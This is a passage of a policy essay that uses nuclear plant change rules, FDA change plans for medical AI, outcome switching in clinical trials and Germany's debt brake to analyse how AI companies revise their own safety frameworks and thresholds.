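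Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015), in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, concluded that the rule itself was adequate. They argued that Edison's evaluation didn't include the design error because nobody had recognised it, and that a separate rule requires operators to verify designs. Their verdict was not independent, because all three were senior NRC officials and the inspector general had criticised the work of offices that two of them now led. But other evidence gives their conclusion some support. Operators of 53 American plants had replaced steam generators under the same rule, which a former head of the reactor office said had worked well.

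No change rule can make an operator report a flaw it does not know about. The eight criteria concern consequences, which Edison could judge only from its own understanding of the design. If the models behind a design are wrong, an evaluation that relies on them will be wrong too, even if everyone is honest. Someone with a different model might notice the error. After the leak, an NRC researcher ran an independent model of the generators and found inconsistencies with Edison's.

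An earlier review might have found the problem. A former head of the regional office told investigators that reviewers would have questioned the design for accepting a mixture of 95 per cent steam by volume around the tubes, when no other plant went above 90. But he also said that a licence review would not have checked the whole design.

Edison had wanted from the beginning to avoid that review. Friends of the Earth quoted a specification that required the supplier to justify replacing the generators "without prior NRC approval". Dapas and colleagues saw nothing wrong with designing a change to fit the rule. That is often true, since an operator who redesigns a pump until it no longer increases the risk has achieved the rule's purpose. But Edison decided to proceed without prior approval in 2006, and the NRC dated the design failures to 2008. By the time Edison completed its screening, finding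 that it needed an amendment would have disrupted a project worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

NRC investigators found no specific signs of wrongdoing, and Edison lost two reactors, so it probably did not take the risk knowingly. The case is worrying because Edison bore a large share of the cost of its mistake and still did not catch it. An AI developer may have less incentive to look for mistakes, because strangers would bear most of the harm from a badly judged release.

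The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, also drafts the guidance on how to apply the criteria, and the NRC endorses it. After San Onofre, the NRC found that a sentence in the guidance about the eighth criterion could mislead operators. Edison had quoted that sentence in its evaluation, although the NRC did not think it had caused the shortcomings there. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* reports that in June 2026 the agency endorsed another of the association's methods as an alternative to the eight criteria.

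### Medical software and changes agreed in advance

McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that makers of medical devices ordinarily need a new submission to the FDA for each significant change to a product. This is awkward for AI software, whose makers may want to retrain it whenever they get better data. The FDA therefore lets them submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) describing certain changes in advance, so that they don't need a new submission for each one. The agency issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024, which covered AI in general, whereas the draft had covered only machine learning (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025). The current version dates from August 2025.

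The FDA's summary, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the modifications the maker intends to make; a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them; and an assessment of their impact, including how a modification might make the device worse. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and if it authorises both, the maker can carry out the listed modifications without a new submission for each.

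Suppose a company sells software that detects 92 per cent of collapsed lungs on chest X-rays of adults. The company expects hospitals to buy new scanners, so its plan allows it to retrain the software on images from two new models. In the impact assessment, the company notes that retraining might make the software worse on older scanners. The protocol therefore requires a test on 2,000 images from hospitals that supplied no training data, and the software must still detect at least 92 per cent of collapsed lungs on old and new scanners alike.

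The first retrained version detects 94 per cent on the new scanners but only 90 per cent on the old ones. The company may think this acceptable, since most of its customers are about to upgrade. It still cannot release the version under the plan the FDA authorised, which requires at least 92 per cent. A second version detects 93 per cent on the new scanners and 92 per cent on the old. The company records the results, tells its customers and releases the update without going back to the FDA.

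A year later, the company wants to sell the software for use on children. It retrains the software by the same method and gets even better results. But the plan covers only adults, so the company needs a new submission. It would generally also need a new submission to change the plan itself, for instance by lowering the required figure to 90. Otherwise it could escape any requirement by changing the plan first.

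Some changes, such as correcting a spelling mistake in a menu, are neither on the list nor important enough for the FDA to review. For these, the company applies the usual test of whether a modification is significant, and it makes the first judgement itself. A list therefore means that fewer decisions depend on the company's judgement, but some still do.

### Choosing between a test and a list

Under a general test, an operator judges a change when it already wants to make it, whereas with an agreed list, the maker and the regulator decide what counts as good enough before anyone has seen the results. The X-ray company might easily have talked itself into accepting 90 per cent once it had a version that scored 90. An AI developer close to a launch faces the same temptation, so a list is the better protection in that case.

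A list works only if somebody can foresee the change. Hospitals replace scanners fairly predictably, but dangerous abilities in AI models are harder to predict. A list of changes agreed in 2023 would have left out many that companies wanted in 2026. A general test covers changes that nobody expected. It also lets operators handle more changes than any regulator has time to read. American nuclear operators carry out about 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year.

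An AI developer could use both a list of planned changes and a no-reduction test. Suppose its threshold T is based on a model's score on a set of questions about biological weapons, and the developer worries that the answers may become public. Its framework could list a plan to replace the questions once a university library holds the answers to a third of them. Outside biologists would write the new set, and the developer would test its last two models on both sets. If either model crossed T on the old questions but not on the new ones, an outside reviewer would have to approve the switch. Raising T would not be on the list, so the developer would have to show that the change passes the no-reduction test or get someone's consent.

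OpenAI's rival-release clause also describes a change in advance, but no outside party agreed to it, and it contains no protocol for measuring whether an adjustment would "meaningfully increase" the risk. The X-ray company's plan would have a similar gap if it required only that a new version not be meaningfully worse.

### What AI safety frameworks lack

Both methods compare a change with something that a regulator has already accepted. AI companies write their own starting point.

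| | Nuclear plant under 10 CFR 50.59 | Medical software with a change plan | AI company's safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a change is compared with | The safety report behind the licence | The device and plan that the FDA authorised | The company's previous text |
| Who first judges an expected change | The operator | The maker, by criteria the FDA has authorised | The company |
| What happens to an unexpected change | The operator applies the eight criteria | The maker asks whether it is significant | The company decides |
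| Who can change the procedure | The NRC | The FDA, on the maker's application | The company |
| Who checks afterwards | NRC inspectors, by sampling | FDA inspectors | Mostly reviewers whom the company invites |

A no-reduction test achieves less when no outsider has approved the original rules. When the NRC licensed San Onofre, it judged that the plant was safe enough as the report described it, so a change that didn't reduce protection would leave it safe enough. No outsider has made that judgement about most companies' frameworks. A developer whose first framework allowed it to release a dangerous model with a weak filter could pass a no-reduction test every year without strengthening the filter.

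A baseline also has to be detailed enough to compare changes against, and San Onofre's safety report did not describe one important calculation in enough detail. AI frameworks are often vague about much more, so when a company removes a safeguard, an outsider may be unable to show that the old text required it.

The rules for AI developers also lack an inspector. NRC inspectors can ask an operator for the calculations behind a decision and cite the operator for a violation if the calculations are inadequate. California makes developers publish material changes to their frameworks, but it employs nobody to examine the changes a developer decided were immaterial. The European Commission comes closer. It can demand documents from developers and evaluate their models, but it does not approve frameworks before companies use them.

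San Onofre shows that inspectors can miss a serious error, particularly if they are inexperienced and see only what the operator chose to evaluate. But the NRC's inspector general could later count 14 changes missing from Edison's screening, because Edison had to keep a description of its plant that the NRC could read. If an AI company decides in an internal memo that a "preview" is not a "release", outsiders have no comparable document to check for the change.

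## Clinical trials and changes made before or after seeing the results

In the X-ray example, the company had to fix its pass mark before it had a result to judge. Researchers who test treatments on people do this for a whole study by writing a protocol before they enrol the first patient. It sets out whom they will treat, what they will measure and how they will analyse the data. They also name a primary outcome, the measurement that will decide whether the treatment worked. Anything else they plan to measure is a secondary outcome. Researchers may change any of this later, and sometimes they should. They judge whether a change was honest or merely convenient mainly by what the people who made it knew at the time.

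### Why researchers commit to one outcome

Suppose a drug does nothing. Researchers compare treated patients with untreated ones, and call a difference "significant" if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5 per cent of the time. If they measure one outcome, they have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If they measure ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and with twenty it is 64 per cent.

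If ten outcomes were independent, a team that picked its primary outcome after seeing all the results could report an effect for a useless drug 40 per cent of the time. The measurement would be real and the calculation correct, and the report would mislead readers only because they did not know about the other nine outcomes. In practice outcomes overlap, since patients who leave hospital early also tend to need less oxygen, so the chance with ten outcomes usually lies between 5 and 40 per cent.

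Vague wording gives researchers the same freedom. Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation*, imagines a 24-week trial whose outcome is "CD4 count", a count of certain immune cells. This outcome could mean the count in the last week, the change since the start, whether the count doubled, or whether it rose by at least 50 cells. A team could calculate all four and report the best one without changing its protocol, much as a developer can keep its rule but reinterpret the word "release".

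Patients can suffer when researchers use this freedom. Drysdale, DeVito and Aronson (2020), in *The FDA has authorised remdesivir for use in COVID-19 patients*, recall study 329, a trial whose researchers reported in 2001 that the antidepressant paroxetine helped adolescents. The researchers had switched outcomes without saying so. A later analysis of the full data found that the drug did not work for these patients and linked it to suicidal behaviour, but by then doctors had written millions of prescriptions.

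Refusing to switch the primary outcome also has drawbacks. In the Physicians' Health Study, which tested aspirin, the committee monitoring the data recommended stopping the trial because aspirin seemed unlikely to reduce deaths overall. There was already evidence that aspirin prevented heart attacks, but Evans reports that the FDA declined to approve it for that purpose because heart attacks were not the primary outcome.

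### How researchers may change a protocol

American rules for drug trials, which eCFR reproduces, require the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) to submit important changes to the FDA. In the later phases of testing, these are changes that significantly affect participants' safety, the scope of the study or its scientific quality, such as raising the dose or dropping a control group. The sponsor can make the change once the FDA has received it and an ethics board has approved it.

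The sponsor can skip this wait only to eliminate "an apparent immediate hazard" to participants. If patients on the highest dose start having seizures, doctors can lower the dose immediately and notify the FDA and the ethics board afterwards. Under the University of Wisconsin–Madison IRB's *Changes to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to subjects*, investigators have five business days to report such a change in a medical device study and fourteen in any other study. They must explain why the change could not wait.

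This exception lets researchers act without consent to protect the people the rules are for, but not to save the study's budget or schedule. By contrast, the escape clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks let the company lower its safeguards.

Readers cannot tell from an ethics board's approval whether anything changed, so researchers also record their planned outcomes in a public registry. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, dates each entry and keeps the earlier versions. Under the CONSORT guidelines, which hundreds of medical journals endorse, researchers should report any change of outcome and the reason for it when they publish their results. The latest edition, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, extends this to unplanned analyses.

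Trials can also keep the results away from the people who might change the plan. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. A monitoring board of outside experts can look at the results while the trial is running, mainly to stop it if patients are coming to harm. Evans suggests three questions about a change of outcome:

- Did the new information come from outside the trial?
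- Has anyone reviewed the trial's interim results?
- Who is making the decision, and what do they know?

He considers the last the most important. A monitoring board that has seen interim results may be the wrong body to choose a new outcome, even if it has seen only combined figures for both groups. If the groups are the same size and 90 per cent of all patients have responded, at least 80 per cent of each group must have responded, so the board knows the drug cannot be far ahead on that outcome. Sponsors and investigators may be unsuitable too, because a doctor who watches patients improve can form an impression of the result before anyone has analysed the data.

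Two trials described in *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* show why it matters which results people have seen when they change a trial's rules. CAPRICORN tested the drug carvedilol in patients with hearts weakened by a heart attack, and its primary outcome was death from any cause. The monitoring board noticed that fewer patients were dying than expected, so a trial of the planned size could not give a clear answer. The steering committee then added a second primary outcome, death or admission to hospital for heart problems. It split the usual 5 per cent allowance for false alarms, giving 4.5 per cent to the new outcome and 0.5 per cent to the old one, so the total risk of a false alarm stayed within 5 per cent. The committee based the change on the overall death rate, not on which group was doing better.

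The other trial compared two leukaemia drugs. After an interim analysis, the investigators replaced the original outcome, complete remission, with the time until the disease progressed, citing the low response rate in one group. The new outcome may well have been better, but the investigators chose it knowing how one of the drugs was performing, so readers cannot tell how far that knowledge influenced the choice.

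Writing an exception in advance helps only if outsiders can also read it in advance. The researchers running ISCHEMIA, a seven-year heart trial, widened its primary outcome in January 2018, eleven months before they expected to finish. The outcome had covered cardiovascular death and heart attack, and they added three more events, including hospital admission for heart failure. Their 2012 protocol allowed an independent panel to change the outcome if too few events occurred. But *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial* reports that the full protocol appeared on ClinicalTrials.gov only in February 2018, a month after the change.

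### How often researchers switch outcomes silently

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues at Oxford (2019) tested whether researchers and journals follow the reporting rules. They examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. They took each trial's planned outcomes from a protocol written before it began or, if there was none, from the last registry entry before the start. They then searched the published report for each planned outcome and for any new ones. If the researchers had declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported and did not judge the reason.

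Only nine of the 67 trials passed. Together, the 67 reports left out 386 of the 915 planned outcomes, including 19 of the 97 primary outcomes, and added 365 new ones without saying that they were new. (*Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* gives slightly different totals for the same project, with 354 outcomes left out and 357 added.) The team wrote to the journals about the other 58 trials.

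| Journal | Trials | Trials needing a correction letter | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5, online |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, as online comments |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | None |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after an average of 150 days |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | None |

CONSORT allows changes to outcomes and asks only that authors disclose them, so editors at the *Annals* missed the complaint when they replied that planning outcomes in advance is important but "not an altar at which to worship". The COMPare team followed this rule when it added two outcomes to its own study at the end and disclosed the change. The *Annals* editors argued more convincingly that the discrepancies they had checked would not alter anyone's reading of the results. Most of the missing outcomes were secondary, and Goldacre and colleagues did not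 measure how many of the switches changed a trial's conclusion.

But earlier research gives some reason to worry about the direction of these changes. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 studies, which typically found a discrepancy in a primary outcome in about a third of trials. Eight of the studies also checked how switching outcomes affected statistical significance, and found that it favoured significant results in half the trials.

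Other replies were weaker. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* said they lacked space for every planned outcome, although the reports in the sample included an average of five undeclared new ones. The *New England Journal* also said that any interested reader could compare the report with the protocol and the registry, but this took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial. Authors were often no better informed than editors, and most of those who replied in *The Lancet* misunderstood what correct reporting requires.

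These journals had promised to uphold a clear standard, and the evidence against them was mostly public. Finding the breaches still took a team of researchers, and two of the five journals refused to print any of the letters. AI companies' frameworks have no equivalent of CONSORT, and outsiders have to make the same slow comparison to find undeclared changes in them.

### The remdesivir trial

One of the most disputed changes of outcome came early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) ran ACTT-1, a double-blind trial of remdesivir, an antiviral drug made by Gilead Sciences. About half of the 1,062 hospital patients received the drug and the rest received a placebo. The original primary outcome was each patient's condition on day 15, on a scale from full recovery to death. NIAID replaced it with the time a patient took to recover, up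 to day 28.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 February | NIAID begins enrolling patients |
| 22 March | Trial statisticians propose the new outcome, with 72 patients enrolled |
| 2 April | NIAID makes the change final |
| 16 April | The change appears on ClinicalTrials.gov |
| 27 April | The monitoring board reviews the results |
| 29 April | NIAID and Gilead announce that patients on remdesivir recovered faster |
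| 1 May | The FDA authorises emergency use |
| 22 May | The preliminary report explains the change |

According to that report, Beigel (2020), the statisticians did not know which patients were receiving the drug and had seen no outcome data. They proposed the change because evidence from outside the trial suggested Covid-19 lasted longer than doctors had thought. When an illness is long, comparing patients on a single day can miss a drug's benefit. Suppose patients typically recover on day 24 without a drug and on day 19 with it. On day 15 most people in both groups are still ill, so a comparison that day may not show the five-day difference.

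Drysdale and colleagues objected that NIAID seemed to have chosen the new outcome because it was likely to give a positive result. In one sense it had, but the 40 per cent figure describes a different kind of bias. If remdesivir did nothing, a statistician who had seen no results would have the same 5 per cent chance of a false positive whichever outcome they chose. Choosing the more sensitive outcome makes a positive result more likely only if the drug has a real effect.

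A second objection is that NIAID may have known results from other trials when it made the change. In The BMJ's *Remdesivir in the plague year* (2020), Dennis Bier and Arne Astrup note that a Chinese trial of remdesivir had found no significant benefit, and that its only promising sign was faster recovery, the outcome NIAID chose. *The Lancet* published that trial on 29 April, nearly four weeks after the change was final, and Bier and Astrup offer no evidence that NIAID had seen its results sooner. But according to KQED's *Remdesivir*, which first appeared in the medical news outlet STAT, NIAID's clinical director, Clifford Lane, said that early results from Chinese studies had prompted the change.

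Even if NIAID had seen those results, the answer to Evans' first question would favour it, because another trial is a legitimate source of new information. A chance pattern among patients in China gives no reason to expect the same pattern in NIAID's trial. But outside results could have shown NIAID which measure the drug could most easily improve, and that might not be the measure patients care about most. Peter Bach, a health policy researcher, told STAT that the right outcome was death. This is a serious criticism, but it also applies to the first protocol, which counted death as one category among several.

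The original outcome also favoured the drug. Beigel, Tomashek and colleagues (2020) found in the trial's final report, *Remdesivir for the treatment of COVID-19*, that patients on remdesivir recovered in a median of 10 days, against 15 on placebo. On the original outcome, their odds of being in a better condition on day 15 were 1.5 times as high as on placebo, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 1.9. By day 29, 11.4 per cent of them had died, against 15.2 per cent on placebo, but that difference could have been due to chance.

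NIAID therefore did not turn a failed trial into a successful one by changing the outcome measure. This is reassuring about the drug, but it is weak evidence of NIAID's good faith, which depends on what its staff knew in March. The change would have been just as honest if the day-15 result had shown no benefit, though far fewer people would have believed that it was.

NIAID handled the disclosure less well. It took two weeks to update the registry, and neither its announcement on 29 April nor Gilead's mentioned the change. Doctors and the FDA were acting on the result three weeks before the preliminary report explained how NIAID had chosen the outcome. The delay also weakened NIAID's defence, because a registry entry on 2 April would have been stronger evidence. The existing entry proves that the change came before the monitoring board's review, but outsiders have only the trial team's word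 for what happened on 22 March and 2 April.

### When the decider already knows the results

ACTT-1 supports the principle that people who change a rule without knowing whom the change will favour can hardly have made it to favour themselves. They may still choose badly, but their ignorance is strong evidence of good faith, and others can check it using dates and sealed data. Knowing whom a change will favour does not prove bad faith, and the investigators in the leukaemia trial may have had an excellent reason for theirs, but people with that knowledge need some other way to convince others.

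One way is to accept a stricter standard of proof. Yarahmadi, Dodd and colleagues (2025), in *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint*, consider a trial that changes its outcome for outside reasons after interim results on the old one have been analysed. The two outcomes are usually related, so if a trial stops early after a lucky result on the first, its result on the second will tend to be lucky too, and an ordinary test would produce too many false positives. In one simulated trial, they calculate that the new outcome should show an effect of 2.09 standard errors (a measure of how far a result stands out from chance), compared with 1.96 for a single ordinary test. ACTT-1 did not need this correction, because nobody had analysed its results before the change.

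AI developers can seldom claim this kind of ignorance, because they have usually tested their own models against a capability threshold before they revise it. When Anthropic dropped its lower research threshold, it had already assessed its newest model against it. OpenAI had its test results for GPT-5.3-Codex when it published its narrower reading of the misalignment safeguards. Companies also lack the separation that trials rely on. At Anthropic, for example, the officer who approves releases also helps propose amendments.

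Even if a developer sealed its test results, it would know that raising a threshold can only make a release easier, though it might not know whether the change would matter for its next model. The statisticians in ACTT-1, by contrast, could not tell whether the new outcome would help remdesivir or hurt it.

Evans describes an arrangement for large, long trials that suits this situation better than blinding. Researchers look at the data from the first stage of the trial to choose their outcome, then test that outcome only on data they collect afterwards. A developer could likewise use what it learned from one model to correct threshold T, but hold that model to the old threshold and apply the new threshold only to its successors. The developer would still have a fair idea of how capable the next model would be, but it could no longer change the rule to release the model that had just failed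 it.

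## Germany's debt brake, with one evasion struck down and one amendment allowed

A government that wants to loosen a limit on its own borrowing usually knows what it would spend the money on, so it can't claim ignorance as the statisticians in the remdesivir trial could. In February 2022 Germany's parliament moved unused emergency credit into a fund for later years, and the country's highest court annulled the transfer. In March 2025 the outgoing parliament amended the limit itself after voters had elected a new one, and the court refused to stop the vote.

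### The limit and its emergency exception

Germany wrote the "debt brake" into its constitution, the Basic Law, in 2009. The rule addresses a form of time inconsistency in which every government is tempted to borrow now and leave its successors to repay. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void* (2023), the federal government must in principle balance its budget without loans. It meets this requirement if it borrows no more than 0.35 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) in a year. In an economy of €4 trillion, that is €14 billion. The limit rises in a downturn and falls in a boom.

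The rule allows extra borrowing in natural catastrophes and other unusual emergencies that the government cannot control and that seriously damage its finances. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, can declare such an emergency by a majority of its members, and must adopt a plan to repay the extra debt.

Amending the debt brake takes two thirds of the Bundestag's members and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, so a governing coalition usually needs support from opposition parties. But it can invoke the exception with its own votes, which gives it a reason to stretch the exception when it wants to borrow more.

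### The 60 billion euros left over from the pandemic

In April 2021 the Bundestag declared the Covid-19 pandemic an emergency and authorised another €60 billion of borrowing, bringing the year's total to about €240 billion. The government turned out not to need the extra money. A new coalition of Social Democrats (SPD), Greens and Free Democrats (FDP) took office that December and moved the unused permission to borrow into a fund for energy and climate projects. The law making this transfer was published in February 2022 but changed the 2021 budget retroactively.

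The transfer was attractive because of how the government counted the debt. Suppose the limit is €14 billion a year, and the government borrows that much while also drawing €15 billion a year from the fund for four years. It takes on €29 billion of new debt each year, more than twice the limit, but counts only €14 billion because it already counted the fund's €60 billion in 2021, when the limit did not apply.

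Members of the conservative opposition, the CDU/CSU, challenged the law. In November 2022 the court declined to block the transfer provisionally, but on 15 November 2023 it declared the law void. It gave three reasons and said that any one of them would have been enough.

The first concerned the link between the emergency and the spending. The court accepted that the pandemic met the written conditions of the exception, but held that the borrowing must also help deal with the emergency. The court gives parliament wide discretion here and does not ask whether the amount is proportionate. But parliament has less discretion as the emergency recedes, and must give fuller reasons each time it uses the exception again.

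The government had argued that climate investment would help the economy recover from the pandemic. By then the pandemic was almost two years old, and the fund's programmes had existed before it. The government did not explain why it had left the €60 billion unspent, or what an earlier transfer to the same fund had achieved.

The second reason was that the Basic Law treats each year separately. Parliament must declare an emergency for a particular year, and permission to borrow lapses when that year ends. The government could not extend the permission by putting it in a special fund. The third reason was that parliament had passed a supplementary budget for 2021 after the year was over, although a budget is supposed to guide future spending.

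The court thus found that the exception had been misused, without deciding whether ministers had acted in bad faith. Anyone could check most of the second and third reasons by comparing dates. The first reason required more judgement, but the court put the burden of explanation on the party that wanted the exception.

It also answered the claim that the government needed the money. If the emergency continued, parliament could declare one again and borrow what it needed at that time. Parliament did so for 2023 that December. The government could therefore still borrow in an emergency, but it had to justify each year's exception in public. OpenAI's rival-release clause, by contrast, has no expiry date, so an adjustment made because of one careless rival could outlast the danger.

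Enforcement took almost 21 months from the law's publication and depended on the opposition's size. A quarter of the Bundestag's members can ask the court to review a law in this way, and the 197 who signed the application were slightly more than that.

### An amendment by the outgoing parliament

The judgment left a large gap in the government's budget, and arguments over money helped bring down the coalition in November 2024. The CDU/CSU won the election of 23 February 2025 and began talks with the SPD. On 4 March the two sides announced that they would amend the debt brake in the outgoing Bundestag.

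Alpmann Schmidt (2025), a legal publisher, explains that the parties could find a two-thirds majority only in the old Bundestag. The seat totals show that they would have narrowly missed it in the new one.

| | Outgoing Bundestag | New Bundestag |
|---|---|---|
| All seats | 733 | 630 |
| Needed for two thirds | 489 | 420 |
| CDU/CSU and SPD | 403 | 328 |
| CDU/CSU, SPD and Greens | 520 | 413 |

In the new Bundestag the three party groups would have been seven votes short of a two-thirds majority. They would have needed votes from the far-right AfD or from the Left, a socialist party that wanted to loosen the limit for public investment but opposed rearmament.

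The Bundestag passed the amendment on 18 March by 512 votes to 206, with no abstentions, according to *Lockerung der Schuldenbremse*, a page on the watchdog site abgeordnetenwatch. That was 23 votes more than it needed. Oppenhoff (2025), a law firm, reports that the Bundesrat approved it on 21 March. The new Bundestag met for the first time four days later.

The amendment exempts defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP from the limit. In an economy of €4 trillion, the first €40 billion of defence spending still counts towards the limit, and the government can borrow to pay for all defence spending above that. The amendment also lets the government borrow up to €500 billion, outside the limit, for a fund for "additional" investment in infrastructure and in making Germany climate-neutral by 2045. The states get some room to borrow as well.

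The CDU/CSU and SPD needed the Greens' votes to reach two-thirds even in the old parliament. Noerr's *German Bundestag approves exemption from the debt brake for defence spending* (2025) reports that talks with the Greens changed the bill substantially, and the climate goal was one result. The two-thirds rule therefore gave a party outside the planned coalition influence over the text.

### Why the court let the vote go ahead

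Several parties and individual members asked the constitutional court to stop the old Bundestag from meeting. The Left argued that the new one was ready to meet and had to do so as soon as possible. The court dismissed this as obviously unfounded (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2025). The old parliament's term ends only when the new one assembles, which must happen within 30 days of the election. The new members could have met sooner, but they had not agreed on an earlier date.

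This reasoning is sound, but it did little to help the parties that complained, because the CDU/CSU and SPD had a majority in the new Bundestag and their plan depended on it not meeting yet. At a meeting on 6 March, they favoured keeping the later date for the new Bundestag's first session.

AfD members argued in a separate case that a dissolved parliament no longer had the legitimacy to use its full powers. The Federal Constitutional Court replied that the Bundestag's president needs no special reason to convene it. A country can't easily do without a parliament for a month, and judges would struggle to determine which decisions an outgoing one can still legitimately take. The Basic Law does not forbid amendments between an election and the new Bundestag's first sitting, though it could.

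The complaint about haste was stronger. Members first saw the draft on 6 March, and the parties were still renegotiating it a week before the vote. Joana Cotar, an independent member who was leaving parliament, said she no longer had an office or staff to help her study the draft. The Bundesverfassungsgericht did not decide whether members had enough time, but compared the harm of wrongly stopping the vote with the harm of wrongly allowing it. Either mistake would irreversibly damage some members' rights, but an order to wait would probably have prevented the amendment altogether, because the old parliament's term was about to end.

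The parties had thus created a deadline that made it harder for the court to give anyone more time. A developer could do something similar by asking its board to change a threshold the night before a launch. The court has since shown little interest in setting minimum periods for considering bills. According to the newspaper taz, the court ruled in July 2026 that a government may submit a 200-page amendment to a bill shortly before parliament votes, which the paper's commentator called a farce.

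### What voters had heard

The CDU/CSU had promised in its election manifesto to keep the debt brake. Nine days after the election, it announced the plan to loosen the brake, and opponents accused its leader, Friedrich Merz, of deceiving voters.

The charge is fair, with some qualifications. Merz had said in November 2024 that the limit could be reformed if the money went into investment instead of consumption or social spending, so attentive voters had some warning. The SPD and the Greens had campaigned for reform, and their voters got roughly what they were promised. But many people who voted for the CDU/CSU because of its manifesto would reasonably have expected it to oppose such a change, or at least to wait.

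The best defence of breaking the promise is that circumstances had changed. At the end of February, after the election, a public quarrel between the American and Ukrainian presidents raised doubts about whether the United States would keep protecting Europe. The Sachverständigenrat (2025), the official council of economic experts, considered debt for defence and infrastructure justifiable in principle. For defence it cited the unexpectedly rapid change in Europe's security, a reason that could persuade someone who had no budget gap to fill.

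It does not work as well for the infrastructure fund. Germany's bridges and railways had been deteriorating for years, and nothing new happened to them between the election and 4 March. The need for investment may still have been a good reason to borrow, but the CDU/CSU knew about that need when it wrote its manifesto.

### Whether the fund paid for additional investment

The word "additional" was supposed to stop the government from using the fund to pay for projects it would have financed anyway. Suppose the government invests €40 billion from its ordinary budget and the fund adds €10 billion. Total investment should rise to €50 billion. If the government also cuts its ordinary investment to €32 billion, the total rises to only €42 billion. The fund has still paid for railway lines, but the cut has freed €8 billion for pensions or tax cuts.

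Dullien and Rietzler (2025), economists at a trade-union research institute, welcomed the fund on the condition that nearly all of the money went to additional investment. Finance News Network's *German Infrastructure Fund Fails to Boost Investment* reports two estimates for 2025, published a year after the vote, which suggest that much of it did not. The ifo Institute in Munich found that borrowing for the fund rose by €24.3 billion but federal investment by only €1.3 billion, and concluded that the government diverted 95 per cent of the money. The German Economic Institute (IW) put the figure at 86 per cent.

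The finance ministry rejected both. It said investment had grown by about 17 per cent to €87 billion, whereas IW counted €71 billion. The total depends heavily on what counts as investment. The ministry also argued that the money had been slow to leave the fund, which is plausible in the fund's first year. In August 2026, Rhein-Zeitung's *Zehn Prozent des Sondertopfs für Infrastruktur aufgebraucht* (2026) reported that the government had used only a tenth of the fund, though the finance minister said investment was now under way.

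Höslinger and Lay (2026), in *Monitoring der Investitionen des Bundes*, tested this defence for ifo in November. They adjusted for the government usually spending most of its investment money late in the year, and still found that more than half of the fund's new debt in the first half of 2026 had not led to additional investment. Since the fund began, the share was nearly two thirds, or three quarters by another method. This was mainly because the government was investing less than usual from its ordinary budget.

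These figures depend on the economists' assumption that, without the fund, the government would have kept investing at its past rate. Nobody can observe what would have happened, and a government short of money might have cut investment. The improvement from 95 per cent also suggests that slow spending explained some of the first result. The economists still make a good case that the fund has not delivered the "additional" investment that was promised.

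The government could do this lawfully because of how parliament put the promise into practice. The amendment requires an "appropriate" level of investment in the ordinary budget, and an ordinary law defines this as 10 per cent of planned spending. *Versprochen, gebrochen* (2025), a comment in the journal *Wirtschaftsdienst*, accepts that a quota is a sensible way to prevent misuse but criticises the design of this one. The government has to meet the quota only when it draws up the budget, so it can plan 10 per cent and then invest less.

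According to iwd (2025), IW's information service, the earlier minimum had been around 11 per cent, and the government reached 10 per cent only by leaving debt-financed defence out of total spending. In an invented example, €45 billion of investment is 9 per cent of a €500 billion budget, but 10.2 per cent of the €440 billion that remains after excluding €60 billion of defence spending. The exclusion can be justified, since a sudden military build-up would otherwise make civilian investment look smaller, but it also lets the government pass the test without investing more.

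Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Germania* reports another example from July 2026, when the government moved €4.2 billion for roads and railways into the defence budget, which it can finance with debt. ifo calculates that this raised the investment share from 9.9 to 10.8 per cent, just above the minimum required to use the fund.

IW (2025) had already concluded that the government formally complied with the rules while spending almost half the money on other things. Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Constitutional Court, told a newspaper that the law setting up the fund might be open to challenge because it does not define additional investment precisely enough. *Ex-Verfassungsrichter* (dts Nachrichtenagentur, 2026) reports that he doubted a quarter of the Bundestag would bring the case, though a state government could.

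A request for review needs a quarter of the Bundestag, which is 158 members in the new parliament. At the election the AfD won 152 seats, and the Greens and the Left won 149 between them. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Grüne wollen wegen Haushalt 2025 nach Karlsruhe* reports that the Greens, who lacked the votes for a review, turned to constitutional complaints by citizens instead. The opposition had been just large enough to defend the debt brake in court in 2022, but after 2025 the Greens, who had helped to negotiate the amendment, were too small to bring the same kind of case over how the government used it.

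### When a correct procedure is not enough

The parties met every formal requirement in March 2025, but their timing still looks evasive. They would no longer hold two thirds of the seats in the new Bundestag, so they passed the amendment in the old one. They could answer that the two-thirds rule exists to ensure broad agreement, and that their 413 of 630 seats in the new Bundestag, or 65.6 per cent, is almost as broad. But the rule matters most in close cases, and the members who could have blocked the amendment had the more recent mandate from voters.

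The amendment restricted the new parliament less than its critics claimed. AfD members told the court that the planned debt would leave the new Bundestag hardly any chance of a sensible budget policy. But the amendment only permits borrowing, and an ordinary majority of the new members could decline to borrow. The minority in the new Bundestag lost something more definite, because it could have blocked the change and would now need two thirds of both chambers to reverse it.

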